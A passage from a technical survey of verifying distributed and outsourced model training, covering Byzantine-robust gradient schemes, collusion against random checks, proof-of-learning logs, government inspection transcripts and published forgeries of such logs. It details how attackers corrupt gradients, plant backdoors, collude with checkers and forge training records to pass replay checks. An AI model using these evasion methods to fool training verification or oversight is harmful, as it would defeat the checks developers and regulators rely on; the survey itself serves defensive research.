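| 4 | 84% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 1% |

The rule has practical problems. The server has to guess p, which only the bad workers know. The check rate also depends on the units of the loss. A language model's loss of 2 in natural logarithms is 2.9 in bits, and switching to bits raises the check rate from 39 percent to 63 percent. Worse, the rule requires fewer checks as the loss falls, so a saboteur who waits until the loss is low before planting a backdoor faces the fewest checks. Gupta and Vaidya offer proofs but no experiments, so it is unclear how the rule would perform in a real run.

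### Voting in threes, then averaging robustly

A developer worried about many bad workers can also accept an approximate result. *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) assigns each gradient to only a few workers, uses a majority vote to remove most of the false gradients, and then combines the winning gradients with an average that resists outliers.

In the experiments, the server randomly divides 45 workers, five of them bad, into 15 groups of three and keeps the groups for the whole run. Each group decides its result by majority vote, so the colluders can corrupt it only if at least two of them are in the group. With random grouping, this happens in 0.43 of the 15 groups on average, and in 60 percent of groupings it doesn't happen at all. On average, then, the 11 percent of workers who are bad corrupt about 3 percent of the group results.

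The attack in these tests is known as "A Little Is Enough". The bad workers estimate the mean and spread of the honest gradients, then all send the same vector, shifted from the mean by an amount that looks like ordinary variation. Robust averages alone cope badly with it. Rajput and colleagues tried three: the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median for each weight separately, and two methods called Multi-Krum and Bulyan, which select gradients that lie close to one another. The table shows accuracy on test images under this attack, for the classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and VGG13-BN on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes):

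| Averaging method | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with DETOX | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |

The gains are large for only three copies, since DRACO would need 11 to withstand five bad workers. But they depend on how the bad workers happen to be grouped. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) considers an adversary that knows which gradients each worker computes and can choose which workers to corrupt. The adversary corrupts two workers in the same group of three and wins that group's vote every time. With 15 workers in five groups, two bad workers then control 20 percent of the gradients, compared with 13 percent if there were no copies.

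ByzShield assigns the copies so that any two workers share little of the batch. For 15 workers, the server divides the batch into 25 parts and arranges them in a five-by-five grid. It assigns the parts using a *Latin square*, a grid of the same size filled with five symbols so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. Each symbol stands for one worker, who receives the five parts in that symbol's positions. Three such squares cover 15 workers and give every part three copies. The server chooses the squares so that any symbol in one overlaps any symbol in another at exactly one position. Two workers therefore share at most one part, and two colluders can corrupt at most one of the 25 parts.

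*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes a scheme called Aspis, which assigns one part of the batch to every possible trio of workers. With 15 workers, there are 455 parts. Each worker receives 91 of them, and every pair of workers shares 13.

With so much overlap, the server can try to identify dishonest workers as well as outvote them. It links two workers if their results match for every gradient they share, then searches for the largest set of workers that are all linked to each other. Honest workers are always linked to each other. If the dishonest workers act independently, each of them disagrees with every honest worker, and the server identifies them all.

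Colluders can avoid this by disagreeing only with chosen victims. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 out of seven are bad. They lie only about parts they share with workers 4, 5 and 6, and always agree with worker 7. The server then finds two equally large sets of workers who agree with one another, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and can't tell which is honest, so it falls back on majority votes and a robust average. The colluders can still corrupt only parts where they hold a majority and any remaining worker is one of their victims.

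The table gives the largest share of gradients that well-placed colluders among 15 workers can corrupt. Every scheme except the first computes three copies of each gradient.

| Bad workers | No copies | DETOX | ByzShield | Aspis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% | 13.2% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 24.2% |
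| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% | 40.0% |

Accuracy broadly followed these shares. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and five copies of each gradient. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack with three or five bad workers, ByzShield had an average accuracy advantage of at least 20 percent over both the plain median and DETOX. With nine bad workers sending reversed gradients, DETOX with a median-based average stayed at 10 percent accuracy, the same as guessing, while the model trained with ByzShield still learned. Multi-Krum did better than ByzShield in that test without any copies, so the extra computation doesn't always improve accuracy.

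Konstantinidis and colleagues used the same model and data with 15 workers, two or four of them bad. Aspis beat the median and DETOX by at least 35 percent under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, but did less well against the cruder reversed-gradient attack. They attribute the weaker result to the large batches Aspis needs, since each batch must contain at least one example for each of the 455 possible groups of three workers.

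Aspis+, a variant for weaker adversaries, assigns 15 workers to 35 trios so that every pair of workers shares exactly one trio. The server reshuffles the workers at every step and records which ones have disagreed with each other. In tests where the bad workers were chosen at random and stayed the same for 50 steps at a time, Aspis+ identified all of them within five steps.

Better placement of the copies makes training slower and requires workers to send more data. With three bad workers out of 25, full training took 3.1 hours with the median alone, 4 hours with DETOX and 10.8 hours with ByzShield, in which every worker sends five gradients per step instead of one. Aspis took up to five times as long as other schemes, and each worker in a pool of 15 sends 91 gradients per step. None of these experiments involved a language model. For one with 405 billion parameters, at 810 gigabytes per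 gradient, each Aspis worker in such a pool would send about 74 terabytes per step, which seems impractical.

Rounding differences between honest GPUs could disrupt any of these votes, but ByzShield's server can tolerate them by grouping nearly equal gradients before it counts.

### Volunteers who check each other

Every scheme described so far relies on a trusted server. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) presents one that doesn't, so that volunteers or small research groups could train a model together. It requires that every participant have access to the full training data and that fewer than half of them be bad.

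At each step, a public random seed determines which examples every participant processes, so anyone can repeat anyone else's work. The participants publish hashes of their gradients, and then each combines one slice of everyone's gradients using a clipped average, which limits how far a single gradient can pull the result.

The participants publish hashes of their gradients before they jointly generate a random number, which none of them can predict or control. They use it to choose one or more *validators* and assign each of them another participant to check. A validator recomputes that participant's gradient instead of contributing one of its own to the next step. If the result doesn't match the published hash, the validator accuses the participant, and all the others recompute the gradient too. They ban the accused if the gradient was false and the accuser if the gradient was correct.

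Recomputing a gradient can't settle every complaint. If one participant says that another never sent its data, nobody else can tell who is at fault. In this case, any participant can force another out, but has to leave as well. Bad participants gain nothing from this as long as they are a minority, because they lose one of their own for every honest participant they remove.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol with 16 participants, including seven attackers. The attackers worked honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until they were banned, and they never accused anyone when chosen as validators. In training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with strong clipping and one validator per step, the model recovered from every type of attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two validators, or one eighth of the group's computation. The participants usually banned all seven attackers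 within 150 steps. Without any attack, strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by 0.6 percent.

The team also pre-trained ALBERT-large, a small language model by current standards, on 16 machines with seven attackers and one validator. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than it could have reached the same loss by training from scratch. The team did not test "A Little Is Enough", the hardest attack in the image experiments, in these runs because it was difficult to carry out efficiently across real machines.

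In open training, one attacker can also join under many names. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest requiring newcomers to compute gradients honestly over many consecutive steps before their work counts. An attacker's influence then depends on its computing power, however many names it uses.

### When the checker is an accomplice

The silent validators in those experiments show how collusion weakens random checks. Suppose a share b of the workers collude, and the checker for each selected gradient is a random worker. With probability b the checker is an accomplice and approves the false gradient. A check rate of q therefore works like a rate of about

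q(1 − b)

The probability of catching a worker that tampers with m gradients falls to 1 − (1 − q(1 − b))^m. With a nominal check rate of 1 percent:

| Share of colluders (b) | Effective check rate | 100 tampered gradients | 500 tampered gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 59.5% | 98.9% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 50.5% | 97.0% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 39.4% | 91.8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 39.4% |

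The loss is slightly smaller in a small pool because participants don't check their own work. If seven of 16 participants are attackers, each attacker can only be checked by the other 15, nine of whom are honest, so the effective rate is 60 percent of the nominal rate instead of 56 percent.

Offsetting collusion by a minority therefore takes fairly little extra checking. If a fraction b of the workers collude, the developer can restore the original odds by multiplying the check rate q by 1/(1 − b), which is 1.43 when b is 0.3. Sending each selected gradient to two checkers is less efficient. Two checkers miss a false gradient only if both are accomplices, so the effective rate rises from 0.7q to 0.91q, but the work doubles. Checking twice as many gradients with one checker each takes the same work and gives an effective rate of 1.4q.

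This arithmetic holds only if the protocol draws the pairings after workers commit to their gradients, as Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol does. Colluders who knew the pairings in advance could wait to tamper until an accomplice was due to check them, and the effective rate would be zero.

A majority vote is more vulnerable to collusion than a check that flags any mismatch. If 30 percent of a large pool collude, they hold a majority in 21.6 percent of random groups of three. In those groups the server accepts the false gradient and may blame the honest worker. The colluders fill all three places, and so avoid a mismatch, in only 2.7 percent of groups. A developer with a trusted way to settle disputes therefore does better to use it whenever the copies differ than to accept the majority's result.

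If a single dishonest company operates all the workers, b is 1 and the effective check rate is zero. The developer then has to recompute some of the work itself or send it to a competitor of that company.

### Models split across workers

The schemes above assume that every worker holds the whole model. Large models often don't fit on one machine, so developers also use *pipeline parallelism*, in which each worker holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next worker. *SENTINEL* (2026) points out that existing Byzantine defences protect the gradients from full copies of the model but not the activations passed between stages. It proposes separate verifier nodes to check each stage.

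In many of these systems, workers that hold the same layers could still check each other by recomputing results, since, as Gorbunov and colleagues note, most of the systems run several workers in parallel at each stage. A checker would need the training data and the exact activations that the other worker received. It would also have to work quickly to prevent damage, because a false activation affects every later stage within the same step.

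## How does a verifier replay a training run from its checkpoints?

A developer who hires one company for the whole run can check its work by repeating parts of the run from the company's own log.

Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, described how to keep a log that allows this. Berghoff, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, was worried about poisoned training data, which is very hard to detect in a finished network. The trainer puts the following into one Merkle tree and signs the root:

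- the architecture, loss function, optimizer, settings and random seeds
- a numbered list of hashes, one for each training example
- for every checkpoint, the weights, any optimizer state, the number of steps so far, and the numbers of the examples used before the next checkpoint

The verifier then picks some segments that the trainer could not have predicted. For each one, the trainer hands over the two checkpoints, the examples used between them, and the hashes that link them to the root. The verifier recomputes the hashes and repeats the training steps. The trainer reveals only the examples from the chosen segments, which helps if the data is confidential.

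The usual sampling odds apply, but Berghoff noticed that one false segment can hide far more tampering than its logged length suggests. The trainer can log an ordinary number of steps for a segment in which it really ran many more, all on poisoned data. A replay would expose this only if it covered that segment. The verifier could favour segments in which the weights moved unusually far, but the trainer could spread the movement out by altering the neighbouring checkpoints. That would make more segments false and so improve the verifier's odds again. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the declared computation with the total implied by measurements such as a data centre's power use, which might also help here. If the trainer hid a large number of steps, the measured total should exceed the declared one.

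Berghoff's scheme assumes that a replay produces exactly the logged weights. A replay on a GPU often does not, and Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to allow for small differences.

### The proof-of-learning protocol

A proof-of-learning log records the weights every k steps, the list of examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. This prevents someone else from copying the log and claiming to have had it first.

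Jia and colleagues have the verifier proceed as follows:

1. Check the signature and decrypt the log.
2. Test whether the starting weights look random.
3. Measure how far the weights moved in each segment, and rank the segments within each epoch by that distance.
4. Replay the Q segments with the largest movement in each epoch, after checking that the training examples match their hashes.
5. Measure the distance between the replayed weights and the next logged checkpoint. Reject the log if the distance exceeds a tolerance δ in any replayed segment.

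The verifier tests whether the starting weights were random, because a thief could otherwise take a finished model, train it for a few more steps, and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. The trainer must name a standard method of drawing random starting weights. The verifier then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer to check whether its weights plausibly came from the distribution that method uses.

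A model fails this test after very little training. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, failed after seven steps on average, when its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The deeper ResNet-50 failed after one step on CIFAR-100.

Many models start from an existing model instead of random weights. The trainer then also has to supply a proof-of-learning for the earlier model, and so on back to a random start. Each additional proof adds a chance of wrongly rejecting an honest trainer. If each honest proof independently passes 99 percent of the time, all ten proofs in a chain pass only about 90 percent of the time.

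Jia and colleagues expect a forger's shortcuts to leave large jumps in the log, whereas honest updates tend to be small, so they rank segments by how far the weights move. This ranking also saves the verifier work.

### Storage and replay costs

A run of E epochs of S steps, with a checkpoint every k steps, produces ES/k checkpoints. The verifier replays Q intervals between checkpoints in each epoch, for a total of EQk steps, or a fraction Qk/S of the run.

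Jia and colleagues trained their models for 200 epochs of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps in total. The table shows the requirements for different segment lengths. The storage figures are based on 512 megabytes of weights per checkpoint, which is Berghoff's estimate for a network of about 134 million parameters. They exclude optimizer state.

| Segment length (k) | Checkpoints | Storage | Training repeated, Q = 1 | Training repeated, Q = 3 |
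|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 40 TB | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 6,500 | 3.3 TB | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 780 | 400 GB | 25.6% | 76.9% |
| 390 | 200 | 100 GB | 100% | – |

Halving the number of checkpoints doubles the amount of training the verifier has to replay. Developers commonly save one checkpoint per epoch, so logging at that interval takes no extra storage, but each epoch is then a single segment and the verifier has to repeat the entire run. Saving the weights at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision halves the storage and, according to Jia and colleagues, adds minimal error.

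The formulas are less useful for large language models, whose developers often train on most of the data only once. With one epoch and Q = 1, the verifier would replay only one segment of the run, so it would instead have to divide the run into shorter stretches and replay the largest updates in each.

A trainer with private data can publish only the hashes of the examples and reveal the examples themselves when the verifier asks for them. In a long run, this protects very little. Jia and colleagues give the expected share of the dataset that the verifier sees as

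1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

With k = 100 and Q = 1, the verifier has seen 95 percent of the examples after ten epochs and practically all of them after 200.

### How closely a replay matches the log

Jia and colleagues measured ordinary variation by repeating honest training from the logged checkpoints with the same data order and settings. They divided the largest difference in weights by the distance between two models trained independently from different random starts, so an error of 1 means the replayed and logged weights are as far apart as those of two independently trained models.

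For ResNet-20, the error was 0.001 when each replay covered one step and 0.955 when it covered the whole run. An honest verifier who repeats all 78,000 steps without restarting from a checkpoint therefore gets a model that barely resembles the honest trainer's. Even to check the whole run, the verifier has to restart from logged checkpoints at short intervals. With one checkpoint per epoch, the error was well below 1.

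Jia and colleagues explain the growth by modeling each step as the exact update plus a little random noise from the hardware and low-level software. They prove that, under this model, the run's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its path is, grows linearly with the number of steps, so the number of paths the training could take grows exponentially.

Software settings that force deterministic operations cut ResNet-20's error over the whole run from 0.955 to 0.569 but did not reduce the error for ResNet-50. They also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The learning rate had little effect until it reached 1, when training probably became unstable.

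The verifier has to set δ above the largest honest error and below the distance between unrelated models, which leaves a wide range. Jia and colleagues conclude that their method tolerates variation in hardware and software, but they report no test in which the verifier replayed training on a different GPU model from the one originally used.

### The claim that faking costs as much as training

Jia and colleagues claim that anyone who fabricates a proof-of-learning has to do at least as much work as the training itself requires. They write this requirement as

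E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A]

where E[C_T] is the expected cost of honest training and E[C_A] is the expected cost of any way of faking the log.

They did not prove it. Their formal conjecture is narrower: inverting a training run with numerical root-finding always costs at least as much as training the same model. A forger who tries this starts from the finished weights and works backwards, solving the following equation for the earlier weights W_{t−1}:

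W_{t−1} − η · g(W_{t−1}) = W_t

Working backwards from the final weight is easy in the four-worker example. Each honest step turns a weight w into 0.8w + 0.6, so a final weight of 1.72 must have come from 1.4, and 1.4 from 1. Nobody knows a formula for reversing a training step in a deep neural network, so the forger has to guess the earlier weights, compute the gradient there, and correct the guess. Computing that gradient takes about as much work as a training step, so each step backwards takes at least as much work as a step forwards.

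A forger could still save work by taking fewer, larger steps backwards. Jia and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, by inverting 50 steps at various learning rates. Above a learning rate of 0.0001, errors grew quickly after a few steps. Inversion also took at least about ten times as many gradient computations as training. On ResNet-20, the inverted log had an error of 0.048 with one-step segments, compared with 0.001 for an honest log. The starting weights that inversion produced for the ResNet models failed the randomness test.

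A thief can also join segments from two runs in one log, first training a new model briefly from a random start and then training the stolen model a little further. The weights jump where the two segments meet. A verifier who replayed 200 random steps, one from each epoch, would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding that jump. But in the experiments the jump was far larger than any honest update, so replaying the largest update in each epoch would expose it.

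These arguments and tests cover only particular ways of forging a log. Other researchers soon found ways that take less computation and still pass the check, including those in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021).

### Model owners and hired workers

Jia and colleagues intended the protocol for two situations. In an ownership dispute, two parties claim to have trained the same model, and a court or other authority has to decide between them. In outsourced training, a hired worker sends a log along with its results, and the model's owner checks the log.

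In an ownership dispute, the verifier has no independent record of what the data order or settings should have been. The true owner chose them freely, so a forger can too, as long as the replay works. The forger already has the finished weights and needs a training history that leads to them and takes little compute to fabricate.

A hired worker has much less freedom because the owner specifies the starting weights, data, data order and settings, and can compare the log with those instructions before replaying anything. The owner also doesn't need to test whether the starting weights are random, because it can use a hash to check whether they are the ones it supplied.

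Unlike a thief, a lazy worker does not have the finished model, so the difficulty of running training backwards does not stop it from cheating. It can skip steps and invent the checkpoints.

Replaying only the largest updates is a poor defence against a worker that skips training. The worker writes the checkpoints, so it can work out which updates are largest before it submits the log. With k = 100 and Q = 1, it could compute one segment of each epoch honestly and change the weights only slightly in the others. The verifier would then replay only honest segments, although the worker had skipped about three quarters of the training.

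Jia and colleagues recognise that a forger who knows Q can exploit a related weakness by filling each epoch with Q large but genuine updates. They suggest increasing Q, adding some random checks, or regularly testing the model's performance. For a hired worker, random checks drawn after it commits to the log seem the better basis, because the chance of checking a forged update then doesn't depend on its size.

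The verifier must also check that the segments form a single run ending in the submitted model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that SciCheck, as described, would let a scientist submit segments from one run and the finished model from another. The verifier can prevent this without any replay by checking that the hash of each segment's final weights matches the hash of the next segment's starting weights, and that the hash of the last segment's final weights matches the hash of the submitted model.

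### Training transcripts for outside inspectors

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted proof-of-learning for governments that want to know whether a company or another country has broken rules on large training runs. Every specialised AI chip would save a copy of the weights in its memory at random moments and record a hash of that copy. Because large models are spread over many chips, each copy holds only part of the model.

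For every such snapshot, the developer would have to supply a *training transcript* containing the settings, the data in order and the intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would replay some of its segments and check that the transcript leads to the snapshot. They could then see from the transcript how much computation the run used and what data went into it.

Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips to read the recorded hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit calculates that they would need to examine 771 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within a month of its end. This assumes that the developer owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that each saves a snapshot every ten days on average.

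Inspectors have a harder task than a judge in an ownership dispute. The developer knows the true transcript and can use it to construct a false one. It may also be willing to use twice the original computation to hide a forbidden run. Even if Jia and colleagues' security claim were true, it would not deter such a developer.

Shavit notes that a developer could claim that a snapshot shows only random starting weights, or present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. One remedy Shavit describes is to require all starting weights to come from a known random number generator and a short seed. Inspectors could then regenerate the starting weights, which is a stricter test than checking their distribution.

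Chips could also record a hash of the settings and data before training begins. A developer who wanted to fake a transcript would then have to commit to it before knowing which weights it must lead to. It is unclear how to do this for the kinds of reinforcement learning that generate their training data during the run.

To keep the data and weights secret, the developer would initially hand over only hashes. The replay would run on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, and the inspectors would learn only the results of their tests. Shavit expects the costs of storage and replay to grow in proportion to the computation a developer uses, and thinks developers would accept a 1 percent overhead much more easily than a 20 percent one.

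No one has yet shown how to make such transcripts reliably hard to fake. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that logging weights on chips is one to five years away. It also proposes testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the examples listed just before it in the transcript. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial replay as an open research problem.

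### Replaying a few layers at a time

All these replays need a trusted machine that can run the whole model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that makes each check smaller. It is meant for clients who pay a provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see. The replay runs on the provider's hardware, inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor where the provider can't alter the computation. The environment used in the paper's tests had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for a full training step of a large language model.

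AFTUNE therefore divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The provider stores the activations passed forwards and the gradients passed backwards between groups of layers at every step, and the weights and optimizer state between groups of steps. It sends the hashes of all these records to the client during training.

To check a block of layers, the protected program loads the block's starting weights, feeds in the stored activations from the layers below, and compares the block's output with the record. It then does the same with the gradients coming back from the layers above. Finally, it updates the weights and compares them with the record too.

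Each block's recorded output is also the next block's input. This chain begins with the client's own data and a hash of the original model. The provider must publish the hash before it knows who the client is.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 2,048 examples. This took 63 seconds when they kept no records.

| Block size | Extra training time | Data stored | Time to replay one block |
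|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, one step | 83% | 333 GB | Does not fit |
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

The three smaller block sizes added less to training time on the larger Qwen3-14B (28, 17 and 11 percent), because hashing took up a smaller share of the work.

These figures are for plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a version of the more widely used Adam optimizer, blocks of four layers and eight steps added 33 percent to the Llama model's training time and took up 207 gigabytes, and each block took 83 seconds to replay.

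Storage is the most serious problem. Even with plain gradient descent, a training job that lasts little more than a minute produces 146 gigabytes of records, or about 7 terabytes per hour. Replay is also slow because it runs on ordinary processors. The Llama run has about 130 blocks of four layers and eight steps each, and replaying them one after another would take around 1.7 hours. But the provider can replay many blocks in parallel without using its GPUs.

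To save space, the provider keeps full checkpoints only at some of the edges between groups of steps, and recomputes the missing weights when the client asks for a block. Recomputing them took up to 15 seconds in the same configuration. The recomputed weights have to match the originals bit for bit, or their hash will be wrong. If a layer uses operations that can't be repeated exactly, the provider has to save its weights at every edge.

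Smaller blocks also make some kinds of tampering easier to catch. A provider that swaps in a different model for a single step falsifies every group of layers at that step, so the client has several chances to catch it. Jin and colleagues calculate that replaying a random 20 percent of blocks would expose the swap 87 percent of the time. If each block contained the whole model, the chance would be 20 percent. But a provider that changes only a tenth of the weights at one step can fit the change into a single block, and the client would have to replay half of all blocks for a 50 percent chance of finding it.

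Clients who are most concerned about one kind of attack can replay the blocks most likely to reveal it. If the provider poisons 10 percent of the examples and packs them into as few blocks as possible, replaying 20 percent of the blocks at random catches the attack 36 percent of the time. Replaying half as many blocks, but only those where the data enters the model, catches it 98 percent of the time.

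The differences between recorded and replayed weights grew as blocks covered more layers or more steps, but remained small. Planting a backdoor by changing the weights directly required changes orders of magnitude larger than these differences. But Jin and colleagues tested only one-off changes, not the gradient-nudging attack of Su and colleagues.

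## How were proof-of-learning records forged, and which repairs hold?

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, by Rui Zhang, Jian Liu and colleagues, showed how to forge logs for finished models in less time than honest training took. This refuted Jia and colleagues' claim, made the same year, that forging a log takes at least as much work as honest training. A second team then found forgeries that need almost no computation. All these attacks use choices that the protocol leaves to the trainer, such as the data or the learning rate, so most repairs take those choices away.

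### Images that leave the weights alone

The forger in Zhang and colleagues' attacks has a stolen model and its training data, but not the log. Jia and colleagues had assumed that a forger could also modify the data, and Zhang and colleagues say their attacks depend on this assumption.

The forger invents a chain of checkpoints from a random-looking start to the stolen weights, each within the tolerance δ of the next. The forger then changes the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, until they produce almost no gradient. When a verifier replays a segment, the weights barely change, so they end up close to the next checkpoint.

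In the toy example, suppose the stolen weight is 1.72 and the verifier accepts errors of up to 0.05. The forger logs 1.00, 1.04, 1.08 and so on up to 1.72, and claims that every observation equalled the current weight. Such observations give a gradient of zero, so each replay leaves the weight unchanged. The result differs from the next logged value by 0.04, which is within the allowed error, so the step passes.

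The forged starting weights also have to pass Jia and colleagues' randomness test, which checks the distribution of the values but not their order. So Zhang and colleagues drew values from the right distribution and arranged them to resemble the stolen weights.

By the attackers' count, each forged step takes 31 gradient computations, one for an ordinary update and 30 for altering the images. Honest training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 takes 78,000 steps with one gradient computation each. The forgery therefore takes less computation than honest training if its log has fewer than 78,000 / 31 ≈ 2,516 steps. A faster version alters all the images in a segment together.

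In the experiments, segments were 100 steps long. A forgery counted as a success if it took less time than honest training and its replay errors were smaller than an honest log's. Very short logs could fail the error test, and long ones took too much time. The table gives the log lengths that met both conditions:

| Data and model | Honest steps | Forged steps, basic version | Forged steps, faster version |
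|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that a verifier can't stop the attack by requiring a minimum number of steps. Their argument is convincing for the ImageNet subset (13,000 larger photographs), where a forged log could be nearly as long as an honest one. But on the CIFAR datasets, no successful forgery had more than 6,000 steps, so a verifier who knew roughly how long such training takes could have rejected them all.

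The forgery also worked when the forger and the true owner used separate halves of CIFAR-10, so a verifier can't rely on finding near-copies of the owner's images in the forged log.

In one failed variant, the forger trains a new model from a random start and then alters a single batch so that the last step jumps to the stolen weights. On CIFAR-10, this took about as long as honest training and left an error of 0.28, compared with 0.03 for the honest log.

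### The dispute over segment length

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) agreed that forgers could beat the protocol but disputed how much Zhang and colleagues had shown. Several members of Fang and Jia's team had designed proof-of-learning.

They could not make the single-jump variant work either, and they explain why. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, while a gradient for ResNet-20 has about 270,000 continuous values. Altering images can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible gradients. The forger is therefore unlikely to find one that leads exactly to the stolen weights, though making the gradient nearly zero is easier.

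The attack by Zhang and colleagues depends on a loose tolerance. On CIFAR-100, they used 100-step segments and a tolerance of 0.1, which accepts errors up to one tenth of the distance between two independently trained models. When Fang and colleagues reduced both numbers by a factor of ten, the attack no longer converged. They argue that the verifier should choose the segment length and can block the attack by keeping segments short, though this requires more storage.

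The two teams also disagree about how much computation the forgery takes. Fang and colleagues timed the published code and estimated that one round of altering images takes as much computation as 14 ordinary gradients, not three. With ten rounds per step, the forgery would take less computation than honest training only for logs of up to about 540 steps. Zhang and colleagues' timings put that limit at 4,000 steps for CIFAR-10.

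### A learning rate close to zero

Fang and colleagues then showed that a forger doesn't need to alter any images. The forger can record a learning rate close to zero, so that no data moves the weights noticeably. It again spaces its checkpoints closely between a random start and the stolen model, and can fill the rest of the log with random data.

The forger only has to calculate the checkpoints, which takes at most as much computation as one forward pass per segment. For a log with 780 segments, this is about 0.3 percent of the computation for 78,000 honest training steps. Fang and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 with a tolerance of 0.008. The verifier replayed every segment, and all of them passed with errors far below the tolerance.

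More checking doesn't fix the flaw, which is that the tolerance stays the same however far the weights move. An error of 0.04 is small if the weight should have moved by 4, but not if the whole logged update was 0.04.

Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that depends on the size of the update:

δ = α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

g is the logged change in the weights, g′ is the change in the replay, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and α is a number the verifier chooses. In the toy forgery, g is 0.04 and g′ is practically zero, so the tolerance is also practically zero and the segment fails. If an honest worker logs a move from 1 to 1.4 and the replay ends at 1.3999, the error is 0.0001 and the segment passes easily.

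With α = 1, this rule rejected forgeries that used a near-zero learning rate and those that used Zhang and colleagues' altered images. In all five runs, it also passed honest models trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual.

But α = 1 is far too loose for checking a hired worker. An update in the right direction but only 51 percent of the correct length passes, because its error is 49 percent of the true update. An update that points almost 60 degrees away from the true one can also pass. It is easy to stop forgers who barely move the weights, but catching a worker that skimps on the computation takes a much smaller α. How small α can be depends on the rounding differences between honest machines. Su and colleagues instead calibrate their tolerance on gradients.

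### Decoys for the verifier

Fang and colleagues' other attack exploits a weakness that Jia and colleagues had already recognised. The verifier checks only the Q largest updates in each epoch, so a forger who knows Q can supply Q large, genuine updates per epoch and invent smaller ones for the rest.

Fang and colleagues tested this with Q = 5 on the same two models. In every epoch, the verifier picked the five decoys and found no errors. The forger has to compute kQ of the S steps in each epoch honestly. With one-step segments, this is five of 390 steps, or 1.3 percent of the training.

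A verifier who secretly replays a sixth update would notice something wrong, but choosing updates at random after the commitment is a better repair. In the one-step case, 385 of the 390 updates in each epoch are false, so a single random draw picks a false one 98.7 percent of the time. The verifier still needs a relative tolerance, because small invented updates could otherwise pass even when drawn.

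### What nobody can prove yet

Closing these gaps does not prove that proof-of-learning is secure. Fang and colleagues show that there is a smallest tolerance that accepts any given share of honest steps, but nobody knows how to calculate it because the noise depends on the trainer's hardware and software. They also leave open whether a forger could get past a verifier that used this tolerance.

Another open problem is how to choose a few updates whose correctness would guarantee that all the others are correct. Choosing the largest updates doesn't provide this guarantee. Random sampling avoids the problem by providing only a probabilistic guarantee.

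The hardest question is whether someone who has the final weights can find a genuine training history that leads to them, at a lower cost than training. Every step of such a history would be correct, so no replay could expose it. Fang and colleagues tried to construct one in three ways:

- They looked for training images that would move a new model towards the stolen one. None of the images did, which suggests that reordering the data would not work either.
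- They generated synthetic data designed to pull the model towards the stolen weights. Getting closer to those weights and reducing the training loss tended to conflict.
- They let the forger manipulate the optimizer. This brought the weights steadily closer, but they were still far away after as much computation as honest training.

These failures are encouraging, but they cover only three methods on two image classifiers. Fang and colleagues conclude that a formal proof of robustness is currently impossible and recommend relying more on cryptographic commitments. If the trainer has to commit to its data in advance, a forger must prepare data for the entire log, not just for the segments the verifier requests.

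### Could different data give the same step?

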